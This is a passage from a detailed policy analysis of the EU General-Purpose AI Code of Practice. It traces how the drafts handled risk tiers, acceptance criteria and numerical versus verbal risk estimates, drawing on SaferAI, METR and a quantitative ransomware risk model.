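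Publications from October 2025 and later cannot have been sources for the code, which was completed in July, but they can still help to trace its origins. Ziosi and colleagues list the code among several proposals that "indirectly build both on risk management standards and frontier safety frameworks" (the frameworks are the companies' own policies). This is the closest thing to a drafter's account of where the code came from, and it contains no reference to the limits used in major-hazard industries.

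### SaferAI's proposal

SaferAI, a French non-profit, made the fullest outside proposal for bringing such limits into AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) was published in February 2025, between the code's second and third drafts. Under this framework, a company starts from a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. Ideally, the company expresses this as probability times severity per unit of time, for instance as a maximum chance of a given amount of economic damage in a year. Where severity is hard to measure, the company can describe the harm in words and quantify only its probability.

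Campos and colleagues illustrate a risk limit for AI with "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Ten percent is 10,000 times the Dutch guide value for accidents with ten or more deaths. The comparison is loose, since the figure is only an illustration and damage to infrastructure need not kill anyone, but it shows how far a limit for AI could be from those used for chemical plants.

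The company then translates its tolerance into measurable indicators. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and a *key control indicator* is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. For a given tolerance, each threshold on the risk indicator implies a minimum for the control indicator, so a more capable model needs better safeguards.

Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to connect test scores with real harm. The experts might judge which cybersecurity task a model would have to perform to make a criminal group ten percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. The entire scheme depends on such judgements, so if the experts are wrong about the link between the task and the attack, the model's developer can meet every threshold and still exceed its risk tolerance.

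Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through democratic processes. Until they do, companies should set and document their own, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. If an AI company accepted a higher risk of mass death than a Dutch chemical plant may impose on its neighbours, it would have to explain why.

The third draft, published a month later, contained risk indicators, which are quantitative metrics that track a model's progress towards a tier. They resemble SaferAI's key risk indicators in name and purpose, but banks have long used that term, and the timing alone does not show that the drafters took the idea from SaferAI. The drafters also did not require an overall risk tolerance, which is the part of SaferAI's approach that came from major-hazard industries and the basis for its indicators.

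Ziosi has since worked with SaferAI staff. Several co-authored the 2025 memo, and others co-authored *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). These collaborations show a shared interest but do not establish that SaferAI influenced the code.

SaferAI's framework has had a clearer effect on how outsiders judge companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria derived from it. The scores measure how far the companies are from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, a standard they had not promised to meet.

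### No ceiling in the drafts

Unlike the Dutch approach, the code sets no maximum frequency for a given amount of harm, and the drafts offer little sign that the drafters ever intended to include one. Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft on General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the first draft as tying mitigations to tiers of severity and mentions no figure for acceptable harm.

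Measure 4.2 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on risk tiers, was the natural place for a numerical limit. Companies had to define at least one unacceptable tier for each risk they identified and explain how they had chosen it. They could define tiers in terms of capabilities, harmful scenarios or "expected harm", among other things. Expected harm is normally probability multiplied by severity, so a company could have adopted something close to a Dutch limit. The measure's numerical target of 100 percent was for the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier, and a company could have met it with tiers written entirely in words.

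The drafters came a little closer in the principles at the front of that draft. They suggested that companies facing a severe risk might have to mitigate it or "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood" of its occurring. Unlike the Dutch planning limits, the principles did not specify a frequency, and neither do the acceptance criteria in the third draft or the final text.

There is therefore little evidence that the code's acceptance criteria draw on major-hazard regulation. The drafters did not name that regulation's limits as a source, the matching words are common safety terms, and the remaining similarities more likely come from ISO 31000 and the companies' own policies.

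## Risk tiers as the form of the acceptance criteria

The drafters relied on risk tiers instead of setting a maximum frequency of harm. Tiers appear in all three drafts and in the final text, but the drafters changed what a tier measures, which risks need tiers and what the highest tier has to mean. By July 2025, a tier was mainly a description of what a model can do, a form several AI companies had been using in their own safety policies since 2023.

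### How the tiers changed over four texts

In the first draft of the code, companies had to sort the sources of each risk into "tiers of severity". These sources included a model's capabilities and its propensities, such as a tendency to deceive users. At least one tier had to be a level at which the risk would be intolerable without appropriate safeguards.

The drafters did not yet know what the tiers would contain. Below the measure, they asked whether a standard or consensus was forming and whether "severity" was the best word, since the AI Act already uses it for one of the two components of risk. Both questions reappeared in the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the official survey on the draft. Participants had two weeks to reply, and each answer was limited to 500 characters, which was enough space to point to an existing scale but not to develop one.

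The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced "tiers of severity" with "risk tiers". In the change note, the drafters say that they gathered scattered requirements in one place and wanted to clarify the role of the tiers, but they do not explain the new name. Companies had to define an unacceptable tier for every identified risk and, where possible, place their tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". They also had to follow any guidance from the AI Office when choosing tiers, including guidance on the unacceptable level of risk, so the AI Office could have set a common limit without amending the code.

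The drafters removed the comparable scale in the third draft, explaining that it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. One company might define a tier by what its model could do and another by the damage it expected, and nobody could place the two on one scale. The drafters also made tiers compulsory only for a list of selected risks, because stakeholders had told them that tiers might not suit other risks.

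The third draft also added requirements that tiers be measurable, that companies explain how each tier related to a harmful outcome (for example, by describing a scenario), and that they describe how they would recognise an unacceptable risk independently of the tiers.

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues required every tier to refer to model capabilities and replaced the unacceptable tier with one that the model has not reached.

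| Text | Basis of the tiers | Risks that need tiers | Tier that must exist | Common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk | Not limited to particular risks | One where risk is intolerable without safeguards | Left as an open question |
| Second draft | Capabilities, scenarios, expected harm, scale and type of use, or a mixture | Every identified risk | One unacceptable tier | Yes, where possible |
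| Third draft | Capabilities, propensities, outcomes, scenarios, expected harm, numerical risk estimates, or a mixture | Selected risks | One unacceptable tier | Removed |
| Final text | Capabilities, with other measures optional | Specified risks, and others unless tiers are unsuitable | One the model has not reached | None |

The drafters attached no change note to the final measure, so their reasons for the last changes have to be inferred. The best clue is a note on forecasting in the third draft. Companies previously had to estimate when they would reach each tier, however they had defined it. The drafters limited this duty to tiers based on capabilities after stakeholders said that outcomes such as widespread economic damage were harder to predict. The same argument would support basing all tiers on capabilities.

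In March 2025, the drafters removed the common scale because companies could define their tiers in incompatible terms. The last change, made in July, weakened that reason by requiring every company to use capabilities in defining its tiers. This would have made comparison easier, but the drafters did not restore the scale.

Under the rule about an unreached tier, a company with three tiers for cyber offence complies if its new model reaches the second, because the third is still above the model. If its next model reaches the third tier, the company has to add a fourth. The scale therefore always extends beyond the model, which helps the company plan ahead. Measure 1.1 requires the company to outline the safeguards that each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far.

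A company does not have to designate any tier as the point at which it would stop. It could keep adding tiers as its models improved and attach safeguards to each. The third draft was not much stricter, since a company could treat a tier as unacceptable only if safeguards were missing, then release the model once it had added them. In the final text, a separate measure prohibits a company from proceeding with an unacceptable risk, but the company's own explanation of how it uses its tiers determines when that prohibition applies.

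### Capability and expected harm

Koessler and colleagues' distinction between capability thresholds and risk thresholds also applies to tiers. The code calls its levels "systemic risk tiers", but a company may define them purely as *capability tiers*, such as the ability to find and exploit a flaw in hospital software without human help. A *risk tier* in the strict sense would be a level of expected harm, such as a given yearly probability that criminals will use the model to shut down a hospital.

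The drafters recognised the difference. The first draft listed "dangerous model capabilities", but they removed the word "dangerous" from the second and explained in a change note that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". They also listed other factors that affect risk, including how a company releases its model, whether users can remove its safeguards, how many people want to misuse it and how vulnerable society is.

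These factors can have a large effect. Suppose a model gives a criminal group a 10 percent chance of shutting down a hospital if the group can get past the safeguards, and each group makes one attempt a year. The figures below are invented.

| How the company releases the model | Groups that try | Share that get past the safeguards | Expected successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| To vetted security firms | 2 | 50% | 0.1 |
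| To any paying customer, with monitoring and refusals | 100 | 10% | 1 |
| As a free download, with removable safeguards | 100 | 100% | 10 |

The capability is the same in every row, but the expected number of attacks rises a hundredfold. A weaker model can also pose as much risk as a stronger one. If it gave each group only a 1 percent chance of success but was free to download, it would lead to about one successful attack a year, as many as the stronger model sold to paying customers. A company that knew only the two models' capability tiers could not tell that they posed the same risk.

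Capability tiers still have a practical advantage, because a company can test a model's skills before releasing it but can only estimate how many criminals will try to use it. If the company defined its tiers by expected attacks, an unchanged model could move up a tier because a new criminal group had formed, and the company might not notice.

A company can hardly write the justification that the final code requires without making assumptions about access, safeguards and attackers. The code allows a company to derive the capability level from a limit on harm, as Koessler and colleagues do, but does not require this. A company can instead choose a capability level that seems worrying and then argue that models below it are safe.

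Capability tiers suit some risks better than others. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among its selected risks and attributed it to model propensities. A model can discriminate without being especially capable, and a more capable model may discriminate less, so it is hard to imagine useful capability tiers for discrimination. The four specified risks in the final text are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These fit capability tiers more easily, although loss of control also depends on what a model tends to do.

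### What the tiers owe to company policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated models from "low" to "critical" in several risk categories, and OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 defined "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further mitigation.

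These policies are much closer to the code's tiers than the Dutch limits on fatal accidents are. In each case, the company describes levels of ability in advance, tests its model against them and attaches safeguards to each level. The drafters described the same logic in the principles of the second draft, with the example of "if-then" requirements: if a model has capability X, the company puts mitigations Y in place.

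There is also more direct evidence that the drafters drew on the companies' policies. In the second and third drafts, they told each company to take account of other companies' publicly available frameworks when improving its own. In the third draft's commitment on company frameworks, they also cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledges that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to explain why companies should disclose whether governments and other outsiders influence their decisions. That measure is separate from the one on tiers, so the citation shows that the drafters were using the pledges but not that they took the tiers from them.

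In Seoul, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Six months later, the code's first draft called for a tier at which risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". "Intolerable" is a common word in safety engineering, but both texts use it for a level of risk that each company defines and that safeguards can make tolerable.

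A smaller similarity between the code's drafts and company policies is the timing of tests. The first draft suggested that companies could collect evidence after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also accounts for better algorithms. The second draft suggested a two- to fourfold increase. Anthropic's 2023 policy had used a factor of four and OpenAI's a factor of two. The drafters did not name either policy as their source, but the figures are more specific than the general idea of testing during training.

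This evidence makes company policies the most likely origin of the tiers. It also suggests how the code came to share the weakness that Ziosi and colleagues saw in those policies. The drafters required a justification and gave the AI Office access to it, but they kept a form of tier that a company can define without estimating the likelihood or severity of harm.

### METR's cyber tier

METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI models, has published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template to help companies write a framework under the code. The template, updated in August 2025, mainly follows the code's final text but also draws on what companies' policies have in common. METR notes that the code does not prescribe the template's tiers and that the suggested safeguards may not be sufficient.

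METR's tier for cyber offence covers models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. Under METR's proposed measure, a model reaches the tier if it can solve, with 50 percent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

To apply the tier, a company would need a set of challenges and evidence of how long experts take to solve them. It would then give the model the necessary tools and try to draw out its full ability. A model that solved 22 of 40 eight-hour challenges (55 percent) would reach the tier, while one that solved 18 (45 percent) would not. But with only 40 challenges, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the test could not reliably distinguish these two results.

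METR attaches safeguards to the tier. Before developing a model in that tier, the company must be able to protect it against theft by most attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

The 50 percent in this tier is a success rate on a test, not the probability of an attack. The tier does not estimate how many criminals would try to use the model, how many would get past the safeguards or how much damage they would do. A company also cannot assume that half of all real attacks would succeed. A criminal who made five independent attempts, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once 97 percent of the time. But staff on a real network may notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

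The eight-hour test also omits the cost limit in METR's definition of the tier, which concerns attacks that cost no more than human experts would. A model could pass by using so much computing power that hiring a hacker would be cheaper. The company could add a spending limit to the test, but it would then have to decide how much an expert's time is worth to a criminal.

The earlier *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows what METR gained and lost by making the cyber tier measurable. Based on the code's third draft, it set the tier at attacks with the sophistication and scale of a nation state's operations, which was close to an example in the code's draft. METR illustrated the tier with scenarios such as a self-spreading program that causes $10 billion to $100 billion in damage. METR also named two public benchmarks but warned that their scores did not clearly map to real-world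 harm.

The earlier version therefore gives a better idea of the harm, but the later one is easier to test. Neither includes a probability of harm. The final code allows a company to combine them by estimating how likely a model that passes the eight-hour test is to enable a $10 billion attack, given its safeguards and likely users.

Cyber offence is one of the easier risks to define tiers for, as other parts of the August template show. For chemical and biological weapons, METR describes a model that significantly raises a non-expert's chance of causing more than 100 deaths. This tier quantifies severity, but "significantly" leaves the change in probability undefined. For harmful manipulation, METR provides no tier, only a note that the company should define a measurable one.

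### Common or company-specific tiers

Because each company defines its own tiers, two companies could place equally capable models in different ones. Yet an attack on a hospital does the same harm whichever company's model the attackers used. Common tiers would let the AI Office see whether one company requires stronger safeguards than another for the same capability. They would also make it harder for a company to move a tier boundary to just above the capabilities of the model it wants to sell.

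Competition is another reason for companies to share a boundary. If a careful company restricts its model at a level of ability that a rival considers harmless, criminals can use the rival's model, and the careful company loses customers without making the public much safer. A shared boundary would reduce the business a company loses by being careful.

Two of the proposals from 2025 would make companies' tiers more consistent. If regulators set the risk tolerance, as SaferAI wants, every company would derive its thresholds from the same limit. Ziosi and colleagues recommend a standard that ties thresholds to likelihood and severity, which could make different companies' tiers comparable even if their wording differed.

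METR's template offers a less formal route, since any company may copy it. For biological weapons, METR uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as its reference point. Their developers had decided, as a precaution, that these models might have reached a dangerous level. METR presumes that any model with similar results on biological risk benchmarks has reached the tier, unless new evidence suggests otherwise. Companies could adopt this boundary without agreeing on a probability of harm. But the three developers acted because their models might be dangerous, so the boundary marks where they became cautious, which may not be where the risk becomes unacceptable.

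One argument for company-specific tiers is that companies release their models differently. A company that sells access through its own servers can block a suspicious customer, but one that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot take it back. The same safeguards at the same capability level could therefore be excessive for the first company and useless for the second. A fixed scale could also become outdated, as the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk may already be, and companies could train their models to do well or badly on a test known in advance.

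Much of this objection concerns the rules attached to the tiers, which could differ between companies even if the tiers were the same. For example, every company could report whether its model had passed METR's eight-hour test, then justify different safeguards according to how it releases the model. The objections about outdated scales and known tests are harder to answer. Someone would have to revise the tiers, keep the challenges secret and make sure every company tried equally hard to draw out its model's abilities. Without a common testing method, models in the same tier could differ greatly.

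Companies' risk tiers could still converge under the final code. The Safety and Security chapter requires frameworks to be at least state of the art, so a company with vague tiers may struggle to defend them once a competitor has published better ones. Companies may also base their forecasts on estimates produced with other providers, which would be easier if they were forecasting the same capabilities. The explicit instruction to align tiers with AI Office guidance is gone, but under a recital, the chapter is to be interpreted in accordance with any guidance the Office issues on the AI Act. The Office could use such guidance to recommend common capability tiers, but the code does not oblige it to.

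## Estimating the risk in numbers or in words

A company that has defined its tiers still has to estimate how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The drafters changed the rules for this estimate twice. They favoured numbers in the third draft, then let companies choose words in the final code. None of the three versions contained a numerical limit on risk, so the final code did not remove one.

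### Three versions of the measure

Measure 8.2 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required companies to estimate each risk with rigorous techniques, which could be "quantitative as well as qualitative, as appropriate". Neither the draft nor ISO 31000 recommends one type over the other.

Under Measure II.4.1 of the code's third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, companies had to state their risk estimates in quantitative terms "where possible and appropriate". If numbers alone were inadequate for a risk, a company could use words or a mixture of the two, provided it could still compare the result with its acceptance criteria.

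For the selected risks, such as cyber offence, companies also had to make their best efforts to use risk indicators, which track a model's progress towards a tier. Suppose a tier begins where a model solves half of a set of hacking challenges. If a company's last three models solved 20, 35 and 45 percent, the company can tell from this indicator that its next model may reach the tier. The drafters asked companies to consider defining at least one indicator for every tier.

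An indicator is a number, but it need not be a probability of harm. A company could therefore have used test scores to partly satisfy the preference for numbers. The drafters' examples of an estimate included a compilation of test results and a description in words of what the model would enable an expert to do. Only their last example resembled the calculations used in major-hazard industries: "our model has an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses".

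In their change note, the drafters said stakeholders had wanted to know what estimation involved. The drafters also said they had added indicators to make it easier to decide from the estimate whether a risk was acceptable. The note contains no argument for a numerical limit on risk.

Measure 3.4 of the final code no longer includes a preference for numbers. Samwald and colleagues allow estimates to be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". A semi-quantitative estimate might be the product of two ratings from 1 to 5, one for probability and one for severity. The measure also no longer mentions risk indicators, and the glossary has no entry for them.

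| Text | Form of the estimate | Risk indicators | Numerical limit on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft, Measure 8.2 | Numbers or words, as appropriate | Not mentioned | None |
| Third draft, Measure II.4.1 | Numbers where possible and appropriate | Best efforts for selected risks | None |
| Final code, Measure 3.4 | Numbers, words or a mixture | Not mentioned | None |

The drafters made a similar change to the forecasts of when a company will reach its next tier. In the third draft, companies had to give these forecasts in quantitative terms where possible. In the final code, the forecasts "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions". The drafters did not explain either change in the final text.

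The final measure is stricter in one respect, because it requires every company to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and a list of test results alone would no longer be enough. But one of its examples of an estimate is the single word "moderate", from which a reader cannot work out either the probability or the severity. The drafters also dropped the requirement that estimates be comparable with the acceptance criteria, which helps explain why an estimate and a tier may have no common unit in the final code.

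Under the third draft, a company could have satisfied Measure II.4.1 by estimating, for example, that its model had a 2 percent chance of causing €5 billion in damage. To decide whether 2 percent was too high, it would have had to consult its own criteria, which it could have written entirely in words.

### What the formats convey

Even without a limit, the format of an estimate determines what the AI Office can learn from it. One hypothetical risk is a 1 percent chance of €1 billion in damage within a year, and another is a 0.001 percent chance of €1 trillion. The table shows how a company might express both. The bands and verbal labels are invented, since the code prescribes neither.

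| Format | Billion-euro risk | Trillion-euro risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability × damage | 1% × €1 billion | 0.001% × €1 trillion |
| Expected loss per year | €10 million | €10 million |
| Matrix with numerical ranges | 0.5–5% × €0.5–5 billion | 0.0005–0.005% × €0.5–5 trillion |
| Matrix in words | "unlikely" × "high" | "extremely unlikely" × "catastrophic" |
| Single score | "moderate" | "moderate" or "critical" |

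The two risks have the same expected loss. They fall in different cells of a matrix, which is useful because a society can recover from losing €1 billion far more easily than from losing €1 trillion. A regulator who applied the Dutch F-N criterion's aversion to large accidents would require damage 1,000 times as large to be a million times as rare. The trillion-euro risk is only 1,000 times as rare, so that regulator would consider it much worse.

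The single score depends on a rule that the reader cannot see. A company that scores by expected loss would call both risks "moderate", while one that scores by the worst outcome would call the trillion-euro risk "critical". Both companies would be using a format the code gives as an example.

The code also permits a probability distribution, which conveys the most information. It could show a 1 percent chance of losing more than €1 billion, a 0.1 percent chance of losing more than €20 billion, and so on up to the worst cases. The AI Office could work out a matrix cell or a score from the distribution, but could not reconstruct the distribution from either.

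Every numerical format also needs a time period, which the code's example of a matrix with ranges omits. A 1 percent chance each year adds up to nearly 10 percent over a decade, so without a stated period, two companies could report the same percentage for very different risks.

### The defects of risk matrices

Risk matrices are popular because anyone can read them and they need little data. Risk analysts also know that they have several defects, which simple calculations can show. Suppose a company calls a probability of 1 to 10 percent "unlikely", a probability of 10 to 50 percent "likely", and damage of €1 billion to €10 billion "high".

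If a risk matrix defines "unlikely" as a probability of 1 to 10 percent and "high" as a loss of €1 billion to €10 billion, two risks in the cell for "unlikely" and "high" can differ a hundredfold in expected loss, from €10 million to €1 billion.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 9 percent chance of €9 billion in damage is rated "unlikely" and "high", with an expected loss of €810 million. An 11 percent chance of €1.1 billion in damage is rated "likely" and "high", although its expected loss is only €121 million. A company that relied on the matrix would prioritize the smaller risk because it sits in the worse cell.

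The same thing happens when a company assesses its safeguards. Under the final code, the Model Report has to compare the risk after mitigations with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A safeguard that cut the probability from 8 to 2 percent would leave the risk in the same cell, while one that cut it from 11 to 9 percent would appear to move it from "likely" to "unlikely".

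Ratings from a risk matrix are also hard to combine. The code requires a decision on each risk and on the overall systemic risk, but there is no arithmetic rule for adding four risks rated "moderate". A company could also improve its ratings by dividing a risk into smaller ones. If it split a 12 percent chance of a major cyberattack into three scenarios of 4 percent each, one "likely" event would become three "unlikely" ones, although the total risk would be the same.

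If the company leaves out the numerical ranges, readers have to guess what its words mean. One person may take "unlikely" to mean one chance in five, while another takes it to mean one in a hundred. The code's examples include a matrix with numerical ranges, which removes this ambiguity, but wide ranges still produce the ties and reversals.

These defects are a good argument for numbers only if companies can produce meaningful ones. If nobody knows whether a probability is 1 percent or 20 percent, a precise figure would be worse than a broad category.

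### A numerical model of ransomware attacks

The most detailed attempt so far to estimate risk in numbers is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), published in December, five months after the code. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Many of the researchers work for SaferAI, which had earlier proposed using expert surveys to connect test scores with harm.

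They first estimated the damage each kind of attack would cause if AI gave criminals no significant help. Their most fully documented example is a ransomware attack in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. The gang steals the company's data, encrypts the original files, and demands a ransom for restoring the files and keeping the data secret.

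The model multiplies four factors to get the expected damage per year: the number of gangs, the number of attacks each gang attempts in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

No register of ransomware gangs exists, so Murray and colleagues estimated their number from scattered reports. They assumed that 700 groups rent ransomware from its developers and that about 200 of these are teams of the right size. They then assumed that 40 percent of those teams attack companies of this size, that 40 percent of these attackers both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of the gangs that do both get in through software flaws. That left about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

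They had two conflicting figures for the number of attempts a year. A calculation of how much work ten people can do gave a ceiling of about 150, while historical data pointed to 350. They settled on 200.

To estimate the probability of success, they divided the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Each probability below is conditional on the attackers having completed the previous step.

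| Step | What the gang has to do | Most likely value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get in through the software flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | Run its own code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | Gather confidential files | 90% | 75–95% |
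| Command and control | Direct its software from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | Encrypt files and disable backups | 80% | 60–90% |

Most steps are more likely than not to succeed, but the gang has to succeed at every one. Multiplying the probabilities gives the attack a 6.4 percent chance of success.

A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, of which $650,000 is for recovery. Ransom adds an average of only $165,000 because Murray and colleagues assume that 30 percent of victims pay. The total is therefore 10 gangs × 200 attempts × a 6.4 percent success rate × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

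This is a rough figure. It multiplies the most likely values of the factors, which generally doesn't give the average outcome. It is also very sensitive to the inputs. If every other factor stayed the same, the total would be about $10 million with one gang and about $410 million with 40.

Because the model consists of numbers, though, its makers could check it against actual ransom totals, which they couldn't have done with a risk rated "moderate". The model implies ransom income of about $20 million a year for these ten gangs, or 100 people. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned as much per person, total ransoms would come to about $600 million. The analysis firm Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The agreement doesn't prove that each factor is right, since errors can cancel out, but a figure of $6 billion would have shown that something was wrong.

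### Adding AI to the model

Murray and colleagues then asked how much the factors would change if every gang had unrestricted use of an AI model with a given level of skill. They measured skill with the 40 tasks in Cybench, which come from hacking competitions, and the 40 in BountyBench, which use real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. They used the hardest task that a model could solve as the measure of its overall skill.

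Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a *Delphi study*, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each factor at each of five levels of difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten factors, this came to 50 sets of answers per expert. To limit the work, the researchers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time.

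Suppose an expert thought an AI model able to solve a certain BountyBench task would raise the chance of initial access from 60 to 75 percent (an invented estimate). If nothing else changed, the whole attack would succeed 8 percent of the time instead of 6.4 percent, and the yearly damage would rise from $102 million to about $128 million. In practice the experts could change several factors at once, so small increases could multiply into a large one.

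A computer combined the experts' answers by repeatedly picking an expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplying the values. The results form a distribution of possible yearly damage, which shows how uncertain the experts were.

Murray and colleagues had the resources to consult human experts on only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible ones.

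They reported results for two levels of AI ability. With a model that matched the best scores as of October 2025 (55 percent of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench), expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. With a model that could solve every task, the estimates were significantly higher still.

Both human and simulated experts estimated the risk in the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities for individual steps differed by less than 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 percent lower. These differences accumulated, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimates.

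The human experts also disagreed, especially about quantities and the hardest tasks. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found that the method also lowered the average, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so cut off the rare, very costly outcomes. An AI company could have mistaken the result for evidence that its model was safe.

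### How far to trust the numbers

The lack of an accident record makes it hard to set numerical limits for AI, and it is also an objection to estimates of this kind. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) accepts that some AI risks, such as loss of control, have no precedent by definition, but notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

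The nuclear precedent shows that a regulator can use expert judgement, but reactor experts know the equipment and how it behaves. Ransomware is an intermediate case. Criminals have been attacking companies for years, so a baseline exists, even if gangs don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. The experts still have to guess the effect of AI.

The method does not work for an entirely new kind of attack. If no amateur has ever sabotaged a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, so the estimated risk stays zero whatever increase it is multiplied by. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks would need a different kind of model. The damage from harmful manipulation is also hard to express in either money or deaths. The case for numbers is therefore much stronger for cyber offence than for some of the other risks the code specifies.

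Another problem is that attackers adapt, so a probability estimated last year may no longer hold. Murray and colleagues cite a gang called Cl0p, which used to steal and encrypt data but now increasingly just steals it. In one industry survey, average ransom payments halved between 2024 and 2025. Murray and colleagues conclude that analysts will have to keep updating and replacing their models, which is reasonable for common crimes that steadily produce new data.

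The risk model leaves out any new defences that companies might adopt, as well as the safeguards on the AI model itself, because Murray and colleagues judged that determined attackers could get past most of them. This omission matters for the code because an AI company needs to know what its safeguards achieve when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that attackers get unrestricted access. If full access would add $200 million in damage a year and one gang in five could get it, the addition would be about $40 million. The company would then have to justify the one-in-five estimate, which is probably the figure it has the strongest incentive to underestimate.

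The hardest objection to dismiss is that numbers can give false precision. A figure like $102 million looks like a measurement, and people may quote it without the assumptions and ranges behind it. Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. A critic who thinks 60 percent is too high for initial access can change it and see how much the total changes. Two people who disagree about whether a risk is "moderate" may not discover that they mean different things by the word.

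That reply is a persuasive argument for building such a model, but a weaker one for basing a company's decisions on the result. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They consider the figures more useful for comparisons, such as which attacks AI makes worse or which defences deserve priority. If two groups of estimators can differ more than tenfold, a company that released models up to a numerical limit would need a safety margin at least that wide.

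The method is also weakest for the largest disasters. The experts gave ranges around an average, and people are poor at intuitively judging how likely extreme events are. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling these events separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage will exceed a certain amount. That probability is almost the only useful figure for the hypothetical trillion-euro risk.

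Analysts usually improve poor estimates by correcting them over time, but this works badly for rare disasters. Murray and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power took decades to refine their methods and learned from failures along the way. Analysts can check an estimate of yearly ransomware damage against each year's reported losses. But if a company puts the chance of a disaster at 0.001 percent a year and none happens for ten years, the true chance could still be 1,000 times higher.

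Collecting fifty sets of answers from each expert took weeks or months for a single scenario, and a company would need many scenarios to cover cyber offence. The expense is less of an obstacle than it seems, because once experts have linked the benchmark tasks to the risk factors, a company can reuse their answers for each new model by entering the model's test results. Several companies could also share the expense, since the final code encourages them to cooperate on risk assessment. Companies would have to repeat the exercise with harder tasks once models could solve all the existing ones.

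Measure 3.4 requires estimation methods that are at least state of the art, so one-word ratings, like vague tiers, would become harder to defend if several companies published better methods. For now, a company could defend one-word ratings by noting that the makers of the most detailed numerical model advise against basing decisions on its figures.

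## What providers and civil society asked for

The drafters did not say why they dropped the preference for numerical estimates in July 2025. The industry papers on the third draft offer little support for the suspicion that AI companies were behind the change. Their objections concern compulsory outside testing, reporting duties and some of the listed risks, and the two most detailed papers do not mention numerical estimates. Civil society groups argued mainly about the list of risks. Few participants on either side wrote about how much risk a company may accept or how it should express the limit.

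### Microsoft's paper in the German lobby register

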